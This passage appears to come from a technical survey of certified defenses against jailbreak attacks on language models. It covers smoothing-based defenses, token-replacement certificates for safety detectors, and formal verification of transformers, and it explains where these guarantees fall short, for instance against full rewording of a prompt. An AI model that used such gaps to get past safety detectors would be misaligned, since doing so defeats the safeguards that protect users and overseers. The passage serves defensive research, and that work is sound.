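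Other groups have changed how SmoothLLM alters the copies. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewords them instead of adding typos, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness, but relies on tests alone. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, first disrupt each copy and then repair it, for example by paraphrasing or correcting the spelling. They took the idea from the denoiser that Salman and colleagues had put in front of image classifiers. Their theorem guarantees that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if the chance α that the model refuses a single copy satisfies

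$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\varepsilon}$$

For 95% success, α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies or 0.62 with a hundred. This is a standard result about averages, and it does not show whether α is that high for an unseen attack. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption. They call the rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change and does not guarantee that it rises. The defense may work well in practice, but "guaranteed" in the title is too strong.

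### Certificates for replaced tokens

Chen and colleagues also derived certificates that do not depend on how fragile attacks are. They certify a safety detector, which only has to label a prompt harmful or safe, so the smoothing argument applies almost unchanged. In one version, the detector votes on copies of the prompt in which each token is hidden with probability β. Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, all of them are hidden, and the copies look the same as copies of the original prompt. In the worst case, the attacker wins every other vote. If the detector flagged a share p of the original copies, it must therefore still flag at least

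$$p-(1-\beta^{d})$$

of the altered ones. Suppose that p = 0.99 and that the detector needs half the votes. If it hides half the tokens, a single replaced token can lower the share to 0.49, so nothing is certified. Hiding 90% of the tokens would certify six replacements. But that leaves fewer than two visible tokens of a 16-token request, and no detector is likely to recognize 99% of such copies as harmful.

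Chen and colleagues proved that replacing tokens with random ones certifies at least as much as hiding them. Using random replacement, they certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a detector based on Llama 3, the average was 6.41, but only for replacements within a padded region, as in attacks that append text. The 2023 attack used about 20 tokens. Unlike erase-and-check, these certificates cover replaced words, but a complete rewording changes far more than two tokens.

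They also considered certifying the model's answer, using a judge to decide whether it is safe. The mathematics is the same, but they expect useful certificates for answers to be hard to obtain. Their main results therefore guarantee only that the detector flags the prompt, and do not cover what the language model would write if it received the prompt anyway.

### Formal bounds on transformers

Unlike convex relaxation for image classifiers, these defenses do not analyze the language model itself. Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. A transformer's attention layers compute weights from the input and multiply them by other values that also depend on the input. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A verifier has to bound both the softmax and the products, and any looseness in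 those bounds carries over to the next layer.

Researchers were still working on tighter bounds for these operations in May 2026, in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and *Vertex-Softmax*. The transformers in that year's verification competition had only two or three layers and classified small images.

Another approach is to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, as Fredrikson's group did for image classifiers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained language models of up to 145 million parameters with a fixed limit on their Lipschitz constant. With a limit of 10, the largest model predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model raised the limit to 10²⁶⁴, which is far too high for a useful certificate. Even a low limit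 would be hard to use against attacks on text, because replacing one token changes the model's numerical input by a sizable amount. The attacker therefore cannot be confined to tiny changes, as is possible with pixels.

*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) describes formal verification as intractable for models with billions of parameters and estimates robustness statistically instead. This scales much better but gives up the absolute guarantee. An estimate based on random changes can also badly understate the danger from an attacker who chooses the worst change.
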